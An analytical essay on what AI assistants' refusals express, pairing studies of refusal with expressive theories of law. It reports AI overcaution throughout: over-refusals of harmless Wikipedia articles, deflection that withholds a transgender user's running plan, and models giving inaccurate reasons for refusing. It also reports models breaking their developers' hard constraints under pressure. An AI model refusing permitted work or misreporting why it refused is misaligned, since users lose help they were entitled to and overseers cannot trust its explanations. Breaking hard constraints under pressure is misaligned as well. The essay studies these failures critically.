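# What an AI assistant's refusals communicate about its values

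## What a refusal is and how an assistant comes to refuse

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. Assistants do most of what people ask, but they decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or a stranger's home address. They also decline some harmless requests.

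People often read a message into an AI assistant's refusal. They may take it as a comment on them for asking, as a comment on a group or trait the request mentioned, or as a sign of what the assistant treats as right and wrong. Often nobody meant to send that message. Philosophers of law have long argued about how an act can express an attitude that no one intended, and linguists study how people convey things they never say. Both bodies of work bear on what a refusal communicates, but applying them requires a clear idea of what counts as a refusal and how an assistant comes to produce one.

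### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, regardless of how it is worded. A model may open with "I can't help with that" and then help, or promise help and supply none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged replies this way in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, where they put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4% of the time. They replied without doing what the user asked 77% of the time, and a safety filter blocked the exchange in the other 2%. The researchers chose harmful requests, so these figures don't show how often assistants refuse in daily use.

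Partial compliance means delivering a recognizable part of the task and leaving the rest undone. In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how the company wants its models to behave, a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, someone fun and active, "no white people". In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant writes the ad, leaves out the exclusion and explains why. Researchers use the term differently. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, apply it to a deliberately general answer that contains no admission of refusing, which they count as a kind of refusal. Under the narrower meaning used by Li and colleagues, a general answer is partial compliance if it contains some recognizable piece of what the user wanted, and a disguised refusal if it does not.

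A disguised refusal is called a deflection. The assistant changes the subject, answers a related question or offers sympathy instead of information, and never says that it is declining. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square and gets a paragraph about a site of great cultural significance, with no mention of 1989. Deflection is less common than open refusal, at least for harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that about one in ten refusals left the user to infer that the assistant would not comply.

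Refusals also differ in their stated reasons. An assistant can say it is unable to help ("I don't have access to that"), cite a rule ("my guidelines don't allow it"), make an ethical judgment ("that would be harmful") or give no reason at all. Claiming inability attributes the refusal to the assistant's own shortcoming, citing a rule attributes it to the company, and making an ethical judgment attributes it to a fault in the request.

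An over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found over-refusals when they told models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social questions. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 3.9% of these requests failed. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, refused to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype" on the grounds that it contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, though an encyclopedia article on that subject can hardly avoid including some.

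A protected trait is a characteristic that anti-discrimination law or a developer's rules single out. OpenAI's rule against hateful content lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by an open-ended "etc." The company's examples show more clearly what its assistant should refuse. The assistant should roast a computer science professor who mentions being short and balding and asks for it, but should not supply taunts about a schoolmate being gay. It should write a roommate ad that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people.

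Stigma is disgrace that a society attaches to a trait, so that people who have the trait count for less in the eyes of others and sometimes in their own. A stigmatizing signal is a message that a trait or the people who have it are shameful, dangerous or lesser. Someone can send this message without saying anything insulting, for example by dropping to a whisper to mention that a neighbour is divorced.

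### Where a refusal comes from

AI assistants refuse mostly because of their training. A newly built language model merely continues text, so its developer trains it further on replies that people or other AI models have graded. Often, a second system called the reward model learns to predict the grades. It then scores the assistant's practice replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grades affect how an assistant refuses as well as whether it does, and they do not always match what users would choose. When Zheng and colleagues showed 480 people different styles of refusal, the style they minded least gave general information and left out the actionable detail. The six reward models the researchers tested undervalued that style.

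Training of this kind produces tendencies, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 100 times to repeat Wikipedia's article on anti-abortion movements, and it refused 75 times. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" on every attempt and never refused to repeat "Skilled worker". A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has a policy of refusing that request.

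Developers decide what to reward partly by writing it down. OpenAI has the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has *Claude's Constitution* (2026). When it announced the constitution, Anthropic explained that Claude models use it to generate training material: conversations in which the document might matter, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. The written rules thus affect replies largely through training, rather than by the assistant simply looking them up each time, and some of their meaning can be lost in the process.

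Both companies admit this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the specification as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts them. OpenAI also revises the specification, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision that August. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, estimated the gap between the rules and the models' behavior. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% adherence to its own developer's document, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores matter less than the general point that a refusal may follow a written rule or may be a mistake that the people who wrote the rule would reject.

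Operators, the companies that build products on top of someone else's model (OpenAI calls them developers), can also give the assistant instructions, which the user usually cannot see. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd, but a new employee would guess that the airline does not want to appear to be predicting delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to give operators the same benefit of the doubt. Anthropic also thinks Claude should simply follow an instruction to avoid emotionally difficult topics, even when a user raises them. By default, the assistant should still be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so a passenger who asks about the weather may be told only that the assistant can't discuss it.

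Finally, a refusal may come from outside the model. Many services run a separate filter that reads the request, the reply or both, and blocks anything it classes as unsafe. OpenAI offers one called the moderation endpoint, and Dai and colleagues ran the same Wikipedia articles through it. It flagged 2.4% of them, mostly for violence, including a biographical article on Joe Biden's family that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. When a filter or an error code is triggered, the user may get a stock line instead of a reply. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returns "Content Exists Risk". Li and colleagues call this kind of block a maximally bare refusal, since it isn't even phrased as the assistant's own reply.

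A user can seldom tell which of these layers caused a refusal, and the model's stated reason may not help. GPT-4.1 often told Dai and colleagues that an article was too long to repeat. It gave this reason, along with a remark about the passage's sensitivity, for the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. That article is long, but the model had repeated more than 380 longer ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that models have learned to use such explanations when refusing, and that nobody should assume they describe the cause. That seems right, and it applies to sympathetic explanations as much as to evasive ones.

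### Three cases

Three invented exchanges illustrate the problem. Each resembles something that developers' rules or outside audits deal with.

In Case A, a user asks whether a well-known living actor is gay. The assistant replies that it can't speculate about anyone's sexual orientation and offers to talk about the actor's films instead. The user might infer that the assistant protects everyone's privacy, that the question was rude, that being gay is something decent people don't bring up, or even that the answer is yes. OpenAI's privacy rule allows its models to share facts about public figures that are generally public and unlikely to do harm. The rule does not mention sexual orientation, so it leaves a good deal to judgment, particularly if the actor has discussed the matter in interviews.

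In Case B, a user asks how many Germans it takes to change a light bulb, and the assistant answers with a joke. When the user asks for the same joke about Nigerians, the assistant replies that it would rather not make jokes that stereotype people by nationality. The user might conclude that the assistant is protecting Nigerians, that it has no objection to mocking Germans, that Nigerians are a more sensitive subject than Germans, or that the software is erratic. This pattern is called selective refusal, in which an assistant refuses a request about or from one group but grants the same request about or from another. OpenAI forbids content that demeans protected groups, and Anthropic does not want Claude to write highly discriminatory jokes, but neither company's rule distinguishes between nationalities. How often real assistants do so has to be measured.

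In Case C, the assistant deflects. A user who mentioned earlier in the conversation that she is transgender asks for a plan to train for a ten-kilometre run. The assistant thanks her for her openness, says that everyone's path is different, and suggests that she speak to a healthcare provider who understands her situation, but it gives no plan. She might think that the assistant is cautious about exercise with everyone. If she has seen a friend receive an eight-week schedule for the same question, she is more likely to think that it now sees her as a medical problem rather than a runner.

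### What the message is about, and what it is not

People can read messages about three different subjects into these refusals, and the three are easy to confuse. A message can be about the asker, for instance that the person who wondered about the actor was prying or that the runner needs a doctor. It can be about the trait, for instance that being gay is a secret to keep or that being transgender is a condition to manage. It can also be about the assistant's own values, meaning what it treats as worth protecting and whom it is prepared to offend. OpenAI has this last kind in mind when it writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda". A single refusal can carry all three kinds of message, and their tones can differ. For example, a reply can be warm towards the person who asked and still treat the trait as a problem.

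None of this settles whether the assistant should have refused. Suppose a user wants the mayor's personal mobile number. OpenAI's rules require the assistant to withhold it, and few people would object. The assistant can say that it doesn't give out anyone's private number and offer the number of the mayor's office, or it can remark that wanting to reach a woman on her private phone is inappropriate. Both replies protect the mayor equally, but the second shows the user that the assistant takes them for a stalker. The reverse also happens, when an assistant courteously refuses a request it should have granted.

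Whether to refuse and what the refusal conveys are therefore different questions, but they overlap, because in some settings refusing sends a message however gentle the wording. Developers' written rules address both, often side by side. One Anthropic list of behaviours it would be unhappy to see includes refusing a reasonable request over unlikely harms, which is an error about whether to refuse, and needlessly assuming bad intent, which is an error about what to convey. Testing has focused more on the first question. Zheng and colleagues complain that researchers doing technical work on refusals score models on whether they refused the right requests, and rarely consider how the refusal came across to the person who received it.

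## How an act can express an attitude: expressive theories of law

It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a message that nobody meant to send. Legal scholars faced this problem long before AI assistants existed, because some laws seem contemptuous of a group of citizens even though legislators seldom say they despise that group. According to an expressive theory of law, the attitude a law expresses helps to make it right or wrong, apart from its effects on anyone's money, freedom or safety. *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes, sets out the version that later critics mainly targeted. It starts with how individuals treat one another and then turns to governments, which makes it useful for thinking about AI assistants, since they are neither individuals nor governments.

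### What it is to express an attitude

Anderson and Pildes define expression as the way an action or statement manifests a state of mind, such as a belief, an emotion, an intention or an attitude. A shrug, for example, can express indifference. To express a state of mind is to put it into a form that other people can recognize. Recognizing it takes interpretation, because the same movement means different things in different settings. A man who burns a piece of paper may be getting rid of rubbish, but if he burns his draft card at an antiwar rally, people understand him to be expressing outrage at the draft.

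Expressing an attitude is different from being caused by it. A musician can play a sad piece without feeling sad, because the sadness is in the music. Similarly, if lawmakers took the vote away from Black citizens merely to please white constituents, the law would express contempt even if the lawmakers felt none. A feeling can also cause behavior that does not express it, as when excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep. Researchers can therefore ask whether an AI assistant's reply expresses contempt without first settling whether a language model can feel contempt.

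Expression is also broader than communication. To communicate an attitude, a person must express it intending others to recognize it by noticing that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to steal a purse, but she isn't trying to tell anyone about it. Implicatures, the implied meanings that linguists study, mostly fall under communication, because hearers find them by asking what the speaker was trying to get across. An assistant's reply could therefore express something even if it has no implicature.

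People can claim an attitude without expressing it. Anderson and Pildes imagine a judge who tells a violent criminal that the state condemns his horrific act, then lets him go unpunished. The public would conclude that the judge did not mean it. They also imagine a well-meaning government that puts up signs at public restrooms announcing that Jews are welcome. The government claims to welcome them, but by drawing attention to their religion, the signs may express unease about having them there. The assistant in Case C thanks a transgender runner for her openness but gives her no training plan, so she has some reason to give the missing plan more weight than the thanks.

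Anderson and Pildes judge what an act expresses by its public meaning, which can differ from what the person intended. Teenagers who sound a car horn at night may intend only to call a friend, yet they show a lack of consideration for the neighbours. A reviewer may hold an author in contempt without realizing it, and so read his novel as simpler than it is. In another example, a white man arriving at a hotel drops his car keys into the hands of the first Black man he sees, who is wearing a business suit and carrying a briefcase. He has insulted a fellow guest, even though he sincerely means no offence.

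The offended person's reaction does not settle what an act expresses either. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), Black residents challenged a traffic barrier that closed off a white neighbourhood. Witnesses testified that it humiliated them, but the Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose. Anderson and Pildes do not say whether the Court got the facts right, but they accept that hurt feelings alone cannot decide such a case.

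Even general agreement about what an act expresses can be wrong. Americans once commonly accepted that a man could respectfully compliment his female colleagues on their looks at work. Feminists pointed out that men did not treat one another this way, and that the habit fitted a long history of keeping women out of responsible jobs. On Anderson and Pildes's account, the compliments were insulting before most people saw it. An interpretation has to make sense in light of a community's history and other practices, so that people could recognize it if they examined themselves honestly, even if they have not done so yet. People can therefore use evidence to argue about what an act means, but nobody has the authority to settle the question.

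### A test of reasons

For Anderson and Pildes, an attitude towards someone is a set of dispositions to notice things about that person, to feel certain emotions and to count certain facts as reasons for acting. A loving parent who sees a toddler push a key into an electrical outlet, for example, is alarmed and treats the danger as an urgent reason to step in. On their account, a person expresses an attitude in action by acting on the reasons it supplies.

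They can therefore test an act by asking whether a person with the right attitudes would accept its goal as a reason for doing it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Staying away from your mother in hospital is permissible, and perhaps required, if you do it because you have a contagious illness and might infect her. The same act is callous if you do it because hospitals are unpleasant. You could switch off the television to avoid something unpleasant without wronging anyone, so the fault lies in treating your own discomfort as a good enough reason for not visiting your mother.

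Consequences still matter under this test, because someone who ignores what her actions do to other people is failing to care about them. But the test doesn't require people to express as much respect as possible. Anderson and Pildes compare it to grammar, which constrains how people say whatever they want to say but doesn't tell them to utter as many grammatical sentences as they can. On this view, a developer could not fix a disrespectful refusal just by adding respectful phrases.

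### Expressive harm

Anderson and Pildes define expressive harm as what a person suffers when someone treats her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to look at the litter and pick it up, but you also suffer from their disregard for you. If the wind had blown the bottles out of their bin, you would have the same litter but no expressive harm. If your neighbours dumped the bottles conspicuously, to declare themselves your enemies, they would be communicating their attitude as well as expressing it, which Anderson and Pildes count as a special kind of expressive harm.

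A 1975 Supreme Court case, *City of Richmond v. United States*, shows how such a harm could matter in law. In 1970 Richmond annexed surrounding land, which reduced the Black share of its population from 52% to 42%. The city later switched from electing all nine council members citywide to electing them by ward, with large Black majorities in four wards. The Court held that the new arrangement had no discriminatory effect, because it gave Black voters power in proportion to their numbers. But it sent the case back to the lower courts to determine whether the city had annexed the land in order to discriminate, which would make the annexation illegal whatever its effects.

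The case is good evidence that judges have condemned a purpose separately from its results, but its scope is narrow. The Court was applying the Voting Rights Act, although it added that such an annexation would have no legitimacy under the Constitution either. In 2000, a divided Court confined the ruling to annexations. The case also concerned what the city was actually trying to do, so it lends little support to the idea that a government can express contempt by accident.

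Cases about religion support that idea better. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued that a government must not convey endorsement of a religion, even unintentionally, because it would be telling everyone else that they are outsiders. The Court relied on her approach in 1989, when it ruled against a Nativity scene at a county courthouse, but abandoned it in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022). Anderson and Pildes's account of constitutional law has therefore held up less well than their account of how acts express attitudes, which does not depend on what American courts decide.

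They insist that expressive harm doesn't depend on hurt feelings. If it did, a government could freely insult people who didn't mind, and an unusually sensitive person could overturn a harmless law. A survey of how users feel after a refusal would therefore be, at best, evidence of expressive harm and not a measurement of it. They also deny that anyone can add expressive and material harms on a single scale and pick the action with the lowest total.

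### Theories about what a law's message causes

Other scholars use the word "expressive" for the causal claim that a law can change behaviour through what it conveys as well as through punishment. Cass Sunstein is the best-known example. Adler, in *Expressive theories of law* (2000), traces how his view shifted. Sunstein had suggested that a society might insist on a law against discrimination for expressive reasons, even without knowing whether it helped minorities. By 1996, in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, he had backed away from the idea that such messages matter apart from their consequences. For example, some people object to trading pollution permits because it treats the environment as an ordinary good with a price. Sunstein did not think this was a good objection if trading saved billions of dollars and protected the environment equally well. He still argued that officials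 should attend to what laws convey, because it can alter social norms.

Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), explains how this could happen without anyone fearing punishment or respecting the law. He argues that law can also change behaviour by helping people coordinate and by giving them information. Two drivers approaching a junction both want to avoid a crash, and a yield sign gives them the same expectation about who will go first, so both have a reason to follow it even when no police are around. When a town bans smoking in restaurants, smokers may learn that more of their neighbours object to smoke than they had realized, and some will put out their cigarettes to avoid disapproval.

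The moral theory and the causal theories can lead to different conclusions about the same refusal. An assistant could express contempt for a group in a refusal that changes nobody's mind. It could also decline a topic for a respectful reason, such as privacy, and leave thousands of users with the impression that decent people don't talk about it. Researchers can test the causal claim with experiments on what people believe about social norms, but those experiments would not show whether the refusal was disrespectful.

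### Adler's objection

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, denies that the message of a law matters in itself. His article shares its main title with Anderson and Pildes's and appeared in the same volume of a law review. He does not deny that official acts can have meaning, but he argues that their linguistic meaning, the sort a sentence has, is not one of the basic things that make them right or wrong. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible will agree that an official should say something if saying it has that result. Adler points out that this does not commit the utilitarian to an expressive theory, because the words matter only for their effects.

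He treats stigma the same way. Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, summarizes the argument that an official message that some group is inferior harms the group's members only if it damages their self-respect, lowers their social standing or keeps them from things they need. Whether it does any of these depends on circumstances, including whether anyone is listening.

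Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler has confused expression with communication. A government that segregates public facilities and underfunds the ones for Black citizens expresses contempt, whether or not the policy has the same meaning as any sentence. They add that equal citizenship is a good in its own right. Because the state acts on behalf of all its citizens, a law that marks some people as inferior makes them second-class citizens, even if most citizens privately disagree with it.

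Adler's reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, accepts much of this. He writes that he had criticized only theories about linguistic meaning, that Anderson and Pildes were defending something else, and that the two sides had "failed to join issue". His original argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to their account of expressed attitudes. They still dispute whether stigma can wrong people when it has no further effects.

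Koppelman tests this with an imaginary king called Rex, who stamps the official papers of his Black and Jewish subjects, fines them for walking in the park and proclaims them inferior. Nobody else in the kingdom shares his prejudices. A private fund repays the fines, and the victims think he is a fool, so their self-esteem does not suffer. Koppelman thinks they plainly have a complaint, though they would have none if stigma mattered only through its effects. He also gives the real example of Vermont, which in 2000 created civil unions that offered same-sex couples all the tangible benefits of marriage but withheld the name.

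Koppelman's other story suits AI assistants better, because it involves no state power. Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, liked to tell how some tourists wandered into the justices' private elevator, took him for the operator and asked for the first floor. He played along, and enjoyed their confusion when they realized who he was. Marshall lost nothing, but Koppelman argues that the tourists had still insulted him and had reason to be embarrassed. He explains the wrong by the human need for recognition, a theme he takes from Rousseau and Hegel. He wants this explanation because, as he notes, other commentators had found that Anderson and Pildes describe expressive wrongs at length without really arguing that expression matters for its own sake.

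These stories are persuasive, but they don't refute Adler. He could say that the tourists should feel embarrassed because assumptions like theirs usually do hurt people, and that our reaction carries over to the rare case where they don't. According to Koppelman, Adler also accepts that courts may sometimes be right to consider what a law expresses, as a stand-in for harms that are harder to trace. So the practical disagreement is fairly small. Both sides can object to an assistant that insults gay users and leaves them ashamed, but they disagree about whether anything is wrong if those users merely laugh.

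### Blackburn's doubts

In *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, Blackburn (2001) sympathizes with Anderson and Pildes but thinks they contradict themselves about groups. They say a group has an attitude only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it. They take this idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who requires members to make the commitment openly, so that they all know about it. Yet Anderson and Pildes also say a legislature can express contempt without knowing it. If expressing an attitude means bringing an existing one into the open, Blackburn argues, a legislature cannot express an attitude it never knowingly adopted.

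Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, defends these theories with the example of a naive legislature that sets up "separate but equal" schools in the belief that it is honouring two cultural traditions. Given the country's history, reasonable people will see the law as racist. Strudler argues that the law reveals something about the legislators, perhaps only that they were careless, while its public meaning is worse than anything they had in mind. This removes the contradiction, but it also lets the meaning of an act differ so much from the state of mind behind it that the act is no longer good evidence of what anyone thinks. Anderson and Pildes had arguably accepted this already when they said that music can express sadness without anyone being sad.

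Blackburn's more damaging point is that almost any act fits many different principles. His drinking coffee at eleven o'clock fits the principle of drinking coffee at that hour. It also fits the principle of either drinking coffee or shouting racial abuse at that hour, but nobody would say he follows the second principle. An act doesn't express a principle just because someone who held that principle would have done the same thing.

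He illustrates the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three editors will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. The first thinks it isn't scholarly, the second that it isn't important and the third that it isn't original, so all three vote to reject it. Yet for each requirement, two of the three think the paper meets it. If the paper was about the philosopher Jacques Derrida, its author may conclude that the journal looks down on work about Derrida, even though most of the editors think the subject important. A user who gets a refusal without an explanation from an assistant is in the author's position, knowing the decision but unable to tell the reasons for it.

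Blackburn's remedy is a stricter standard of evidence, which he calls Credibility. We may attribute a goal or belief to a group only if we have no other credible way to explain what the group openly did. Suppose a club admits only people who live north of a river, and the only relevant difference is that everyone north of it is white and everyone south of it is Black. If living north of the river has nothing to do with the club's purposes, we can conclude that the rule is racist, even if no member ever mentioned race. A state that flies the Confederate flag might say that it is honouring the dead, but this becomes hard to believe if the state has turned down other memorials that lacked the flag's associations.

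The two methods sometimes give different answers. Anderson and Pildes think that a town which puts only Christian symbols on public land at Christmas treats its other residents as outsiders, whatever the council intended. Blackburn thinks the council may just be continuing a tradition that most residents enjoy, so nobody can infer that it wants to promote Christianity. Which method is better depends largely on whether one is trying to discover a hidden purpose or to judge how an act fits into its surroundings. Blackburn's standard is better for discovering a purpose, but it is less useful for judging the hotel guest who hands over his keys, since his insult had no purpose.

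Blackburn proposes a different account of thoughtless acts, one that does not need the idea of expressive harm. The noisy teenagers failed to consider neighbours whom they should have considered, but they were not following a principle of ignoring them. We can say this without looking for a hidden meaning in what they did. A rule against such failures might rest on rights or on ordinary harm. A speed limit rests on ordinary harm, yet the police do not have to show that a particular speeding driver endangered anyone. Blackburn writes that talk of expressive harm is "window dressing" whether the rule rests on harm or on rights.

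Strudler objects that a theory concerned only with good consequences cannot explain what is wrong with stigma. He describes a judge who leaves a segregation law in place because striking it down would cause unrest and, in the long run, more stigma. Strudler argues that the judge fails to give the law's victims full respect by even weighing the matter this way. But a consequentialist would deny that respect rules out such weighing, and Blackburn leaves room for rules that do not rest on consequences. Blackburn's proposal therefore survives the objection, and it is often the easier one to apply to AI assistants. We can ask whether the assistant in Case C could have left out the training plan and still attended to the runner's actual request, without having to decide what principle it was following.

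### Whether a good message can justify a refusal

Most of this debate concerns messages that count against an act, but some people also defend restrictions because of the good message they send. One argument for banning hate speech is that the ban expresses a society's opposition to it. Maxime Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech Laws* (2020), asks why a government could not express its opposition by speaking out instead. Defenders might answer that a ban is a stronger or more direct message, or that a government that permits hate speech is complicit in it. Lepoutre argues that these answers either fail to show that a ban sends a better message than speech, or work only if bans reduce hate speech. If bans do reduce it, that is already a reason to have them, and their message adds little to the case.

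A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it has its assistant refuse to discuss ethnic stereotypes at all, to show that it opposes prejudice. The assistant could show this just as well by explaining where a stereotype came from and why it is false. The developer would need another reason for the refusal, such as evidence that the explanation would do harm.

### Applying the test to Case A

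In Case A, the assistant declines to say whether a well-known actor is gay. Whether that expresses respect depends on the goal.

One possible goal of refusing to guess whether an actor is gay is to let the actor decide who knows about their private life. A person who respected the actor and gay people could accept this reason, but she would have to apply it evenly and refuse just as readily to guess that an actor is straight. She could also decline to avoid passing off a rumour as fact, which shows respect for the actor and for the person asking. Or she might want to protect the actor from people who would punish them for being gay. That reason takes other people's hostility into account without sharing it, but she would need to word her answer carefully, because keeping a secret for someone's safety can look like shame.

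Other goals fail the test. An assistant that declines on the grounds that being gay is embarrassing treats it as a disgrace. If it declines because the subject is supposedly indecent, it treats a gay actor's orientation as sexual material, even though hardly anyone would find it indecent to mention another actor's wife.

A refusal meant to spare the company complaints is harder to judge. A company can reasonably worry about complaints that its assistant spreads false claims about people. But if the complaints come from people who dislike any mention of homosexuality, the company would be acting on their contempt, much like lawmakers who disenfranchise Black citizens to please white voters. The assistant's refusals would express that contempt even if the company didn't share it.

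The assistant's words are compatible with all these goals, so one reply proves very little. Blackburn's standard suggests what other evidence to check. If the actor has spoken openly in interviews about being gay, neither privacy nor the fear of spreading rumours explains a refusal to say so. If the assistant tells users which actors are straight, it isn't protecting everyone's privacy equally. Even then, a less sinister explanation may remain credible, for example that the model learned sensible caution in training and now applies it too widely. Blackburn would then find no hostile purpose, though he could still fault the developer for failing to consider gay people. Anderson and Pildes would go further and say that a careless refusal can itself express disrespect, as the teenagers' horn does.

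### Where the analogy with law is weak

A refusal carries no sanction, whereas the law's coercive power, as *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (2017) points out, extends beyond criminal punishment into everyday transactions. A refusal withholds help that the user can often get elsewhere, and it changes nobody's legal standing. Anderson and Pildes's argument that a stigmatizing law turns people into second-class citizens therefore does not apply to refusals. Their hotel guest and Koppelman's tourists also had no authority but still insulted someone, so the case against disrespectful refusals has to rest on insult. One might answer that an assistant has something like an official voice because it gives the same reply to millions of people. That is a claim about influence, and it needs the kind of evidence that Sunstein's and McAdams's theories call for.

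The refusal in Case A also didn't come from a legislature. Anderson and Pildes can attribute purposes to Congress partly because its members accept certain documents, such as committee reports, as authoritative statements of what a bill is for. Nobody voted on the refusal, and perhaps nobody at the company ever considered that question, so it is unclear whose attitude the refusal could express.

Finally, refusals come with no public record of reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their general rules and explain many of them, but they do not justify each reply, and a model's own explanation may be false, as when GPT-4.1 replied to Dai and colleagues that an article was too long to repeat. No court hears evidence about a refusal and issues a binding interpretation. Finding an actual purpose, which decided the Richmond case, is therefore much harder here, and the theory has to rely more on public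 meaning, the part of it that Blackburn trusts least. Outsiders do have one advantage over a court, because anyone can ask an assistant about a hundred actors, gay and straight, and compare the replies. Nobody could rerun Richmond's annexation with a different population to see whether the city would still have gone ahead.

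## Whose values a refusal expresses

When the assistant in Case A won't say whether an actor is gay, a user may conclude that "it" thinks being gay is shameful. "It" could mean the company that wrote the rules, the trained model, or the character the model presents, the polite helper who says "I". These can differ, so a refusal may be good evidence about the values of one but not the others. OpenAI's privacy rule doesn't mention sexual orientation, but a model trained under it might still refuse requests containing the word "gay", and the character might seem broad-minded in every other conversation.

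### What the developer wrote

The developer's written values are the easiest to identify, because anyone can read them. A refusal is good evidence of a written rule if the rule covers the request and the refusal would be surprising without it. Sometimes the wording of a refusal meets this test better than the decision to refuse. *SpecEval* audited a version of OpenAI's rules that required models to keep most refusals to one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement such as "I can't help with that". OpenAI's GPT models followed this rule well, and most other models did poorly. Anthropic's models often gave long refusals with commentary that could seem judgmental. A curt refusal from a GPT model was therefore decent evidence of the rule, and a user who took the curtness for disdain was reacting to a style that OpenAI had prescribed.

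In general, though, models follow their developers' rules too loosely for anyone to infer the rules from their behaviour. *BMMS* (2026), a test of compliance with published specifications, put models under pressure to break rules that OpenAI's *Model Spec* marks as hard constraints. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, broke them 41.5% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.5 broke them 31.7% of the time. Two Claude models, whose developer had no part in writing the document, broke the same rules 22.0% and 23.2% of the time, so someone guessing from behaviour alone which company wrote the *Model Spec* would have guessed wrong.

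### What the model is disposed to do

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, including untried ones. A refusal is good evidence of a disposition if the model still refuses when the user rewords the request, but stops refusing when the reasons for helping become strong enough. This assumes that models have stable preferences, which researchers dispute.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the assumption by asking models to choose between pairs of statements about possible outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, some weaker and some stronger. To take an invented example, a model that would rather see a town clean up its lake than build a stadium should still prefer the clean-up if it also brings back the fish. The researchers compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked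 whether a model's preference for a statement ever fell as the statement improved. In 59.5% of the comparisons, averaged over 16 model configurations, the preference never fell. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. When shown two versions of a statement side by side, the models picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time, which suggests they could tell which version was better.

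The test is strict, since it counts a dip from 50% to 48% as a failure, and the models' preferences mostly moved in the right direction. It also measures choices between statements, which may not carry over to refusals. But the models were far less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about protecting life and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, a refusal to discuss someone's religion is weaker evidence of a settled disposition than a refusal to help poison a river.

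### What the character stands for

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. In a story by one of Anthropic's models, a man called David gives a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. It makes sense to call David ambitious without calling the model ambitious. Similarly, Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's values, even if attributing values to the underlying model is questionable.

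They are unsure how much this explains. The model might only be working out what the Assistant would plausibly do, or it might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. It may also drift out of the character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the default Assistant character, and found that deliberate prompting and some kinds of ordinary conversation could move a model away from that character.

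A refusal is therefore good evidence about the character only if the character produced it. A block by an outside filter doesn't qualify, and a refusal that an operator ordered is only weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the refusal fits what the character does elsewhere. Users can judge the assistant in Case C by its actions as well as its words, as readers judge people in novels.

### A company as a group with attitudes

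Attributing a refusal to the developer raises another difficulty, because a developer is a group of people and perhaps none of them ever thought about the actor in Case A. Anderson and Pildes argue that a group can hold an attitude that no single member holds if its members are jointly committed to expressing it.

They explain joint commitment with the example of a street buried in snow. Several neighbours start digging, each wanting the street clear. Even if each knows what the others are doing and they divide the work sensibly, they are not yet clearing the street together, because any of them could go indoors without letting the others down. They start to act as a "we" when they agree to do the job, or when they let someone else, such as an association of block leaders, agree on their behalf.

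Such a group can be kinder than its members. Every member of a block association may dislike a certain resident, but if they have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of the association's business, the association can still be friendly to him and invite him to its parties. Similarly, an AI company's employees may privately enjoy ethnic jokes but still commit themselves to a rule against demeaning content. When the assistant refuses to tell a joke because of that rule, the refusal expresses the company's attitude.

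Refusals that no rule requires are harder to attribute. The people who grade practice replies may each mark down those that mention a sensitive trait, out of personal unease and without any agreement to do so. The reward model will then learn to score such replies lower, even though nobody committed the company to that preference. A filter that reacts to a word is even further from a joint commitment. The company caused these refusals, but on Anderson and Pildes's account they do not express an attitude that it holds.

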